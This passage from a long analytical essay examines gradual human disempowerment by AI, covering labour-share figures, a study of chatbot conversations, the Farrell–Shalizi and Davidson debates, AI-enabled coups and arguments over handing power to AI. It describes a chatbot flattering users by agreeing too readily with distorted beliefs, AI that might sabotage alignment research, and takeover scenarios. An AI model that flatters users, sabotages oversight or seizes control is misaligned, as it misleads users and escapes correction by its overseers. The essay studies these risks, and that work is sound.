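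The decline is also slow compared with what the new-risk view predicts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the labour share in the third quarter was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, a fall of less than one percentage point. At the tax rates in the example above, wages would supply less than half of revenue once the labour share fell below 40 per cent. If the share kept falling by 1.6 per cent a year from 52.8 per cent, it would reach 40 per cent in about 17 years and 10 per cent after more than a century. Drago and Laine's prediction therefore depends on a much faster change than anyone has yet observed.

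No government has yet lost most of its revenue from taxes on wages or replaced most of its police and soldiers with AI. Claims about how states would behave after that are predictions, and historical comparisons are only partial.

### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Researchers have begun to look for a more personal kind of disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they published the study, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

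By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that does not express what she thinks. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no less empowered.

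To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It mostly rated the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what a person really values or what she did next.

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
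|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | 0.018% |

In the worrying conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, in some cases that government agents were following them, more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

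Chatbot conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale that allows quite large mistakes. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, these errors would make up half of the 0.076 per cent. The count also misses some cases, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations that mattered, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

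Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, though this may be because different people were sending in ratings. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This partly supports the claim that existing incentives can reward harmful results, since a company that trains its chatbot to win approval may also train it to say things users will later regret.

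The link to gradual disempowerment is more speculative. Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to compete against people working without it before AI systems compete against people directly. The work of these human-AI teams could take over the market if it costs less, even if it reflects human values less well. The study did not test this, and it had no comparison group. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner might otherwise have asked a friend or an astrologer, and nobody knows whose advice would have left her with more control over her life.

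## Whether AI is one more impersonal system

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use knowledge others have gathered. If the comparison is right, AI may be another of the impersonal systems people have lived under for two centuries.

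### A Singularity in the past

Technologists use "the Singularity" for a future moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change life beyond recognition. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the Industrial Revolution was the Singularity. By 1918, technology had transformed daily life in ways nobody had predicted, and markets and bureaucracies had spread across the world. Shalizi described these as "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing" that keep expanding although they have no purposes. He wrote that they treat even the people who staff them "like straw dogs", which the ancient Chinese honoured during a ceremony and then threw away.

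Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell extended this idea to chatbots in an essay for The Economist, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). They were responding to an internet joke that drew a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from an H. P. Lovecraft story, wearing a smiling mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled against their makers, and many people who shared the joke feared AI would too. In a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell answers that AI will not overturn us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already".

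The most convincing argument that AI adds nothing new in kind is roughly that people already depend on systems that nobody fully understands or can switch off. On this view, a worker who loses her job because world prices fell has no more control over the result than an applicant whom an AI system rejects. People who warn that humanity will lose control are assuming that it had control of markets and states to begin with. AI can cause harm without having intentions, as markets do. People made the older systems more bearable with laws, unions and elections, and they can do the same with AI.

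### What a summary leaves out

The central idea in Farrell and Shalizi's work is coarse-graining, which means describing something complicated by keeping some of its features and dropping the rest. A physicist does this when she describes a gas by its temperature instead of tracking every molecule. Large societies need such summaries because no buyer or official can know millions of people individually. But the summaries are "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the missing details from them.

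Suppose twenty people in a town need a daily visit from a carer. Nineteen of them need 20 minutes, and one man, who is deaf and has dementia, needs two hours. If the council gives everyone the average, 25 minutes, the total is right, but nineteen people get 5 minutes more than they need and the man gets 95 minutes too few. A market or a language model could fail him in other ways.

| System | What it takes into account | What it leaves out | What the man gets |
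|---|---|---|---|
| A market for carers' time | What each family will pay | How badly each person needs care | Nothing, if richer families outbid his |
| A benefits category, "needs help washing" | Whether a person fits the category | Differences between people in it | 25 minutes |
| A language model that drafts care plans from past records | What such records usually recommend | Needs that are rare in the records | 20 minutes |

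A more capable model might account for his diagnosis and recommend two hours. But a model that recommends 20 minutes for everybody is already right 95 per cent of the time, so a company that judges its model by average accuracy could gain at most five percentage points by getting cases like his right.

The choice of summary can also give some people power over others, as Farrell and Shalizi emphasise in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In an example they take from the historian William Cronon, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, the warehouses that bought from farmers, learned to exploit the grades.

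To take an example with invented figures, suppose the top grade may contain up to 2 per cent dirt and sells for $1 a bushel, while the grade below sells for 90 cents. An elevator owner buys 100 bushels with 1 per cent dirt for $100, and another 100 with 3 per cent dirt for $90. Mixed together, they contain 2 per cent dirt, so he sells all 200 bushels as top grade for $200. He makes $10 only because the grades don't reflect differences in cleanliness within each grade. Farmers suspected the owners were cheating them, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

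Farrell and Shalizi think AI may make such complaints even harder to express than older systems do. A farmer could learn the grading rules, but people may have no words for the details that a model discards. In *AI as Governance*, which he reprinted in his newsletter Programmable Mutter as *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026), Farrell suggests that AI might become a fourth way of coordinating society, alongside the market, bureaucracy and democracy. But he expects its effects to be "aftershocks rather than the quake itself", smaller than those of industrialisation.

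### States and corporations as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman (2023) makes a similar comparison in *The Handover* but draws a more worrying conclusion. He calls the rise of modern states and corporations "the First Singularity". He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an artificial man, built out of people but much stronger than any of them. Hobbes wanted a machine that would work even with a fool in charge. Modern states are also easier to copy than earlier ones. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, but the same basic kind of state has helped make both rich.

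Runciman thinks states and corporations are defined by their ability to act, whereas Farrell and his co-authors think people tend to mistake markets, states and AI models for agents. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. If so, states and corporations as Runciman describes them could dominate people, but a market could not.

Runciman writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to fully escape their human make-up, but that thinking machines "may change that". He worries that states, corporations and AI systems might cooperate and leave people out. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* highlights his suggestion that people could share the fate of horses, which engines made useless within a few decades. One can therefore accept that AI resembles older artificial agents and still think it poses a new risk.

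The historian Jill Lepore also traces a new danger to older developments in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", according to Szalai's review, *Rule by automation* (2026). In Lepore's account, it grew out of a sensible wish for efficient government, which led from counting people in a census to giving them identification numbers and eventually to treating them as obstacles. She takes from Hannah Arendt the idea that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous (Harvard FAS, *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*).

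Lepore's worry about superfluous people is close to the new-risk view. But she also thinks a handful of billionaires steer what looks like rule by machines, which is closer to the existing-politics view, and she believes citizens can still take back control. Szalai finds Lepore's picture of the older liberal state a little sentimental, because badly paid workers who rush to vote before the polls close have rarely experienced that kind of democracy. If Szalai is right, many people have less to lose than Lepore suggests, though Miller's and Fujiwara's studies show that even hurried votes can save lives.

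### Systems that run on people

The comparison between AI and older impersonal systems may fail because the older systems depend on people. Shalizi notes this difference in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), where he says that markets, corporations and states not only take in the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". He was explaining why language models were "still-minor members" of the same family. But the new-risk view holds that AI will replace the people in those systems, who will then lose the influence their work gave them.

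The deaf man's case shows what could be lost if robots replaced carers. A carer with orders to stay for 25 minutes can see that he needs longer. She can stay anyway, complain to her manager or tell a journalist, and if enough carers refuse to work under the rule, the council has to change it. If a robot makes the visits, the rule may be the same, but nobody is there to break it or object to it. Farrell and Shalizi cite the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that an official can use an unusual case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence.

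Some people close to power want to remove these human parts. Dean Ball, who later drafted most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose some of their meaning at every level of management. He predicted that managers would soon be able to command up to millions of AI agents that obey without question. Around the same time, either Farrell or Shalizi asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of expert officials would harm national security. The person answered that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, so most of those jobs would have to go anyway.

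Farrell and Shalizi think such people misunderstand what officials do. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to weigh immediate help for unemployed people against spending that would revive the economy. Suppose one project creates 100 jobs and adds $10 million to output, while another creates 60 jobs and adds $14 million. The first is better only if a job is worth more than $100,000 of output. A computer can do this calculation, but it can't determine from data alone how much a job is worth.

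This is a good argument that AI won't end politics, but a weaker one that people will keep their place in government. An official has no objective answer either, so AI could replace her without choosing any better, as long as it is cheap and acceptable to whoever is in charge. A president could decide what a job is worth and have AI apply that figure everywhere, and no official would be in a position to object.

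Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will let dictators see everything. They cite the political scientist Eddie Yang, who argues that repression leaves a government short of the data it would need to predict unrest, because frightened people hide what they think. Older states had similar gaps in their information. In Maoist China, provinces reported harvests much larger than the real ones, the central government took grain on that basis, and more than 30 million people starved. The population suffered most from that ignorance, though, and a state that misjudges its people and no longer needs them might treat them worse than one that understands them.

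Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than either its supporters hope or its critics fear. That would frustrate a would-be dictator, but also voters, who influence agencies mostly through the politicians they elect.

### Whether models are still summaries

Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. They accepted that an artificial agent was possible in principle, but thought existing systems were very far from being one. They also expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new.

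The achievements of late 2026 are hard to fit into this description. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and a computer has checked every step. Claude could not have summarised an existing proof, because nobody had found one. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents had completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

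Farrell and colleagues can point out that they never said models could only repeat what people had written. They expected models to find connections across human knowledge that no single person could see. They can also argue that Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, and that the proof still rests on what earlier mathematicians wrote, as human proofs do. But if a "summary" of human writing can help settle a question that mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years, we learn little about which jobs it can do from calling it a summary.

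A proof is also an unusually favourable case, because a system can try many approaches and a computer can check which ones work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Jaffe and Sherburn report a more impressive result in *TasteVal* (October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks and was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. Neither test involved a decision like how long a carer should stay with a deaf man, where no score can settle whether the decision was right.

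Whether models are agents also matters less for gradual disempowerment than for the danger that AI will rebel, where it is crucial. Gradual disempowerment requires only that employers and governments can use AI in place of people, and machines without goals have replaced workers before. Farrell and colleagues themselves mention the human "computers", who did calculations for a living until machines took over the work.

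Their article does identify one way in which AI still depends on people, since models learn from human writing and from workers who rate their answers. Writers and the companies that distribute their work have always needed each other and argued about how to divide the money. But writers have less leverage over AI companies than miners once had over factories, because factories ran out of coal when miners struck, whereas existing models keep what they have already learned if writers strike. The companies lose only what the writers would have written next.

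### People who own and regulate AI

Companies own and deploy AI systems, customers choose whether to buy them, and governments can restrict them. In a review of The Handover for the Literary Review, Blake Smith describes states and corporations as our best means of restraining AI. Farrell and colleagues note that earlier technologies also came under control. Libel law and professional editors made print less harmful, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission did the same for American finance. These protections took long campaigns by people inside and outside the industries and needed constant revision.

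Institutions can also slow AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every such obstacle, and they ask how drug testing could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had called AI a "normal" technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They were not predicting small effects, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

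The evidence on how quickly organisations are adopting AI is mixed. Farrell's *AI as Governance* cites a survey, with data from the late 2010s, in which only 6 per cent of American firms used AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports a share of about a quarter, based on Census Bureau figures. The two surveys may define AI differently, and a firm can use AI to draft emails without replacing anybody. Still, organisations seem to be adopting AI over years rather than generations.

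Slow adoption is a better objection to a sudden takeover than to a gradual loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario does not require an abrupt jump in AI capabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, raises a stronger objection by pointing out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people. However, nothing in the results of 2026 suggests that progress is about to stop.

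The record of regulation is encouraging, but it comes from a time when every institution depended on people. When Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries, the potteries needed workers and the state needed taxpayers and soldiers. We can infer that people with leverage can use it to write rules, but not that a state would pass such laws if it needed hardly anyone. People still have a good deal of leverage now. Ownership is less reassuring because it guarantees at most that some humans stay in charge.

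### Facts and emphasis

The two sides disagree partly about facts. They differ on how much of the work inside markets and states AI can take over, including the unusual cases that Farrell and Shalizi think it will handle badly. Researchers could study this by following agencies that automate their decisions and recording how many staff they keep and what those staff still decide. The two sides also differ on how fast the change will come, which researchers can measure with surveys of firms and figures for the labour share. The hardest question is whether institutions that no longer need people would go on serving them, because nobody has seen a clear example.

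Other disagreements are mostly about emphasis. Farrell may be right that AI will change the world less than industrialisation did, but a smaller change could still be the first to remove people from the systems that govern them. There is also no sharp line between a difference in degree and a difference in kind. In the simple bargaining model, for example, what citizens supply can decline steadily and still leave some room for concessions, until one more small decline leaves none.

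Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to study what AI is doing to institutions now, and they think arguments about superintelligence get in the way. They say they are not trying to predict the future. Kulveit and colleagues ask where the same changes might lead if they continue. The two projects are compatible, but emphasizing one over the other affects which remedies look sufficient. If AI is one more bureaucracy, then published rules, hardship clauses and a right of appeal may be enough, as they might have been for many Dutch parents. If AI also makes people unnecessary, those protections will last only as long as somebody with power has a reason to keep them.

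## Whether everyone would lose power or only most people

Kulveit and colleagues think all humans could lose power, including the owners of AI companies and the heads of governments. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, doubts this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will keep power while most other people lose it, an outcome called power concentration.

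### Davidson's objection

Davidson argues that if AI did all the work, people would earn no wages, but the human owners of land, factories and data centres would still receive income from them. The owners could have AI invest this money for them. Even if a law let AI systems earn and keep wages, companies can add computing power quickly, so competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

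People with money would also keep influence over culture. AI systems might write most songs and films, but human customers would decide what sells. Some people would buy things that harm them, as they do now. Davidson expects them to lose money and status, and expects others to copy people who are visibly doing well.

Davidson's argument about the state depends on how few people would need to cooperate. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If AI is aligned, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant whether current policies will cause them to lose power, and they have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all lose control under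 these conditions.

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end in power concentration. All humans could still lose power after researchers solve alignment, but he guesses that this is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. No calculation supports this guess, which appears in notes he calls very rough. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a risk can deserve attention even if others are more likely.

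AI might also be slightly misaligned, so that it serves people imperfectly but doesn't try to seize power. Davidson finds this version of gradual disempowerment the most distinctive, but doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, and if those systems were reasonably honest, they would probably improve alignment. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI that seeks power.

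Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined AI companies that stop offering truthful assistants because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. The companies' own leaders then come to believe that nothing is wrong, and successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place, becomes popular. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it is unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and their employees would want truthful systems for themselves.

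### Living on capital

Even if Davidson is right that capital income would go to humans, most people own very little capital. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's estimates of household net worth (what a household owns minus what it owes) for the second quarter of 2026.

Suppose that wages vanish and every dollar of wealth earns the same return. Each group's share of income then equals its share of wealth. If the government taxes all income at a rate t and pays the money out equally to every household, a group's share becomes

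(1 − t)w + tp,

where w is its share of wealth and p is its share of households. For the poorer half of households, a 30 per cent tax gives 0.7 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 50, or 16.6 per cent.

| Households | Share of wealth, and of income without the tax | Share of income with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 28.2% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | 16.6% |

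The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the lower-earning half of American adults received about an eighth of national income before tax in 2014. They ranked people by income rather than wealth, so the comparison is rough. But without the tax, the economy would have to grow more than fivefold before 2.3 per cent of it equalled an eighth of today's. The poorer half would be much better off than now if the economy tripled and the tax was in place.

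The poorer half had $4.28 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). That is roughly $64,000 for each of its 67 million or so households, and a 5 per cent return would bring each one $3,200 a year. Much of this wealth is in homes, which save their owners rent but provide no cash for food. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the poorer half's holdings at only 1.1 per cent of the total. If all income went to the owners of these assets, the poorer half would receive 1.1 per cent of it without the tax and 15.8 per cent with it.

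The tax therefore matters far more to these households than the assets they own. It supplies 15 of their 16.6 percentage points in the table, or about nine-tenths of their income. It should be popular, because on average it benefits every group except the richest tenth, but in Gilens and Page's data even policy changes with strong public support failed more often than not. Voters would have to get this tax passed and then keep it, and they would not be able to strike if a government cut the payments.

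To make people less dependent on yearly payments, Davidson suggests that the government could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. If it moved 30 per cent of all wealth into equal accounts, incomes would have the same distribution as in the last column of the table. Kulveit objects that people would still need the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does today, when all property already depends on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a person who lives on her savings cannot. A market crash could do similar damage. After the American housing crash, the poorer half's share of wealth fell below 1 per cent.

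### How owners and rulers might lose control

Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI is aligned, in the sense that a system does roughly what its developer wants and approves. He expects institutions to align AI with their own interests, which may not be those of any person in them.

Suppose a finance ministry uses AI that follows the tax code and the ministry's written procedures. If a minister tells it to overlook a friend's unpaid tax, it refuses, much as Raffensperger refused President Trump. Most people would want it to refuse. But if the same system also drafts the next tax code, and ministers sign laws they cannot understand, the ministry will keep running without anyone controlling it.

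The ministry could instead use AI that obeys the president personally. Kulveit thinks this would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that officials and citizens would fight it. A rule that protects the public from one powerful person can therefore also contribute to everyone losing control.

Davidson asks why the people in charge would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also points out that a state's formal goals include protecting its people, so AI that followed those goals should protect them too. Even an AI system that no individual can redirect could be under collective control, as long as enough people understand what it does. The US Constitution works this way, since Congress and the states can change it together although no single American can.

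Owners and rulers might keep their titles but lose their influence. Kulveit compares them to British kings. Royal officials were collecting customs by the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they charged and how he spent the money. The department that collects customs today is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what to charge or how to spend the money. On this view, a company could earn money in its shareholders' names while giving them little say in how it operates.

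Critics replied that English kings lost much of their power through violence. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion. Later monarchs knew what could happen if they resisted. But force does not explain the whole decline. Since 1708, no monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, and the crown kept losing influence for two centuries without another revolution in Britain. The comparison is also imperfect because kings lost power to other people, who wanted it for themselves. Many shareholders know almost nothing about the companies they own and still receive dividends.

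Competition could weaken even owners who try to stay informed. Suppose two people own companies of equal size. One lets AI make every decision, and her company grows by 30 per cent a year. The other insists on understanding each major decision, so his grows by 20 per cent. After twenty years, his share of their combined value has fallen from 50 to 17 per cent. He is still 38 times as rich as at the start, so at most he has lost power relative to her.

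Davidson accepts that people would do almost none of the work or decision-making, but sees no reason competition would force them to give up ownership. An owner could grow her wealth faster by letting AI make as much money as possible without supervision, and then spend it as she liked. Whether she has lost anything important depends on whether the AI would hand over the money and change course when she asked.

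One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a worse bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI takes over everything they own. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because the others would need power in the short term to have any later. Leaders who wanted to stop competing would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

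These replies show how leaders could lose some control, especially if they disagree about the danger. But they do not explain in detail how a few dozen people with excellent advice would lose all of it. Davidson therefore seems right that power concentration is more likely, even if his factor of ten is too precise.

### An AI representative for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. A delegate might read proposed laws, challenge a mistaken debt and find other people with the same complaint. But Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such delegates would help only somewhat.

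Kulveit imagines, for illustration, that people have 60 per cent of the world's influence and corporations and states have 20 per cent each. If every person gets an AI representative, corporations and states will get them too, and they can afford more computing power. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but its lawyers are human, and a clever opponent sometimes beats them. He expects a cheap AI model to lose to the best model a company can buy. A company's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, whereas personal representatives serve millions of people who want different things.

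Inequality between people matters too. If households bought computing power in proportion to their wealth, the average household in the richest 1 per cent would have about 700 times as much as the average household in the poorer half. Nobody knows how much of an advantage that would give the richer households. Kulveit's research group tried to find out by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but had to stop almost all of this work for lack of funding.

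The advantage of a stronger AI system probably depends on the dispute. Robodebt's victims needed somebody to notice that income averaging was unlawful and that thousands of people had the same problem. Even a fairly cheap AI representative might have done that within weeks. It would probably do worse in a negotiation over pay or land, where a stronger system could better predict how much the other side would accept.

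In the bargaining model, AI representatives reduce c, what citizens lose by withdrawing their cooperation, but they do not change d, the share of a ruler's income that citizens supply. A lower c can make a small concession possible where none was before. But if d is zero, withdrawing cooperation does not reduce the ruler's income, however well the representatives organise citizens. Citizens may still have votes and legal rights, so AI representatives would be most useful while elections and courts still worked.

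A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed that the government should run a giant parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. Making them equally powerful would prevent rich people from buying better representatives, but the government would have to set up the parliament and obey it. Kulveit also concludes that people would need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. AI representatives could help people keep such a state but could not replace it.

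### Drift and deliberate seizure

Power might also concentrate because somebody seizes it. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. The developers of military AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves. In the past, leaders needed many people to cooperate if they were to seize or keep power, and Milošević fell partly because the Belgrade police refused. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

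Davidson thinks gradual power concentration would work differently, with owners collecting profits, employers replacing workers, and governments paying less attention to people they no longer needed. Nobody would have to break a law or intend the result. He worries more about coups because they would concentrate power further, perhaps in one person rather than in thousands of owners, executives and officials. Disagreements within a large elite can help people outside it, as in 1832, when Britain's Parliament extended the vote partly because many members of the elite wanted reform.

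A coup also gives people a clearer moment to resist. An officer can refuse an illegal order, and developers could design military AI to refuse one too. There may be no such order when people lose influence through thousands of lawful purchases and budget cuts.

Gradual disempowerment could make a coup easier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects it to continue until much of the military runs without people or citizens have much less connection to the state, and that he then expects a coup or another fast loss of power. Keeping people in the army and civil service could therefore reduce the risk of both gradual disempowerment and a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also links economic concentration with the breakdown of democratic institutions, though he presents this as a severe but unlikely outcome.

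### Choosing to hand over power

People might choose to give AI more power because it makes better decisions than they do. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI. He compares keeping humans in charge when aligned AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

Bales distinguishes incapacitation from disenfranchisement. If AI made people healthier, richer and better able to pursue their plans, they would not be incapacitated, but they would still be disenfranchised if humanity could no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Handing a decision to AI is delegation, like letting a surgeon operate, only if people can take control back. Otherwise they are at the AI's mercy, and on Pettit's account of freedom, a person at a master's mercy is not free even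 if the master is kind.

Davidson could answer that aligned AI would return control whenever people asked. But after fifty years of laws written by AI, people might not know when to ask for it or what to do next. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

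In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing power to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view compare it to letting self-driving cars take over once they are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

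Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

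Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. The three executives' statements are weak evidence of what they will do, because all three work for companies that build AI to do more of people's work, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier.

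Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, but governing consists largely of tasks, such as checking benefit claims, drafting regulations and deciding which streets the police should patrol. A government might have a good reason to give each of these tasks to AI, and AI might end up doing most of the governing without anyone having proposed it. Amodei does see a danger in using AI to help build more powerful AI. He wants people to supervise this work, since AI could otherwise improve faster than people can control it.

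Handover could also happen even if few people want it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, who now works at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone and called this "not my preferred outcome" but better than everybody dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites a single estimate, by Teslo, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover.

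Unlike Williams, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial matches Amodei's earlier statements. But Mowshowitz argues that AI companies reject handover without having a workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligent AI. He also quotes Teslo as saying that some developers want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop themselves. The Victorian potteries had a similar problem until Parliament passed one law for all of them, but AI companies compete across borders, so a law in one country would do less.

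### Oligarchs who need nobody

If Davidson is right, a few humans would still make the main decisions and most people would have little say in them, as in most of history. The existing-politics view would then be correct on this important point, and it would be misleading to say that humanity had lost control.

But earlier elites needed other people. Charles I needed Parliament's money, Milošević needed his police, and slave owners lost income if their slaves died or escaped. Even if rich Americans now have far more influence over policy than anyone else, they still need people to staff their companies and buy their products. With capable enough AI, they might need neither workers nor customers. The poorer half's 16.6 per cent of income would then depend on whether the owners of capital were willing to pay the tax, or whether elections and courts could still make them.

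The owners might be generous, since the tax would still leave the richest 1 per cent with 23 times the average income. But, like Qatar's citizens, people who lived on that generosity would have little say in how long it lasted.

Oligarchies have also changed when their rulers died. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the death of its dictator, Francisco Franco. A wave of strikes in 1976 helped persuade his successors that they could not govern without wider support. Successors who needed no workers, soldiers or taxpayers would have had less reason to hold elections.

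## Gradual loss of power compared with sudden loss of control

Davidson expects a few rulers to keep power, but only as long as their AI systems obey them. In a sudden loss of control, the systems stop obeying, so presidents and shareholders lose power along with everyone else. Most early warnings about AI concerned this danger, which usually involves an AI system with goals its makers did not intend.

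### How a takeover might happen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument has roughly five steps:

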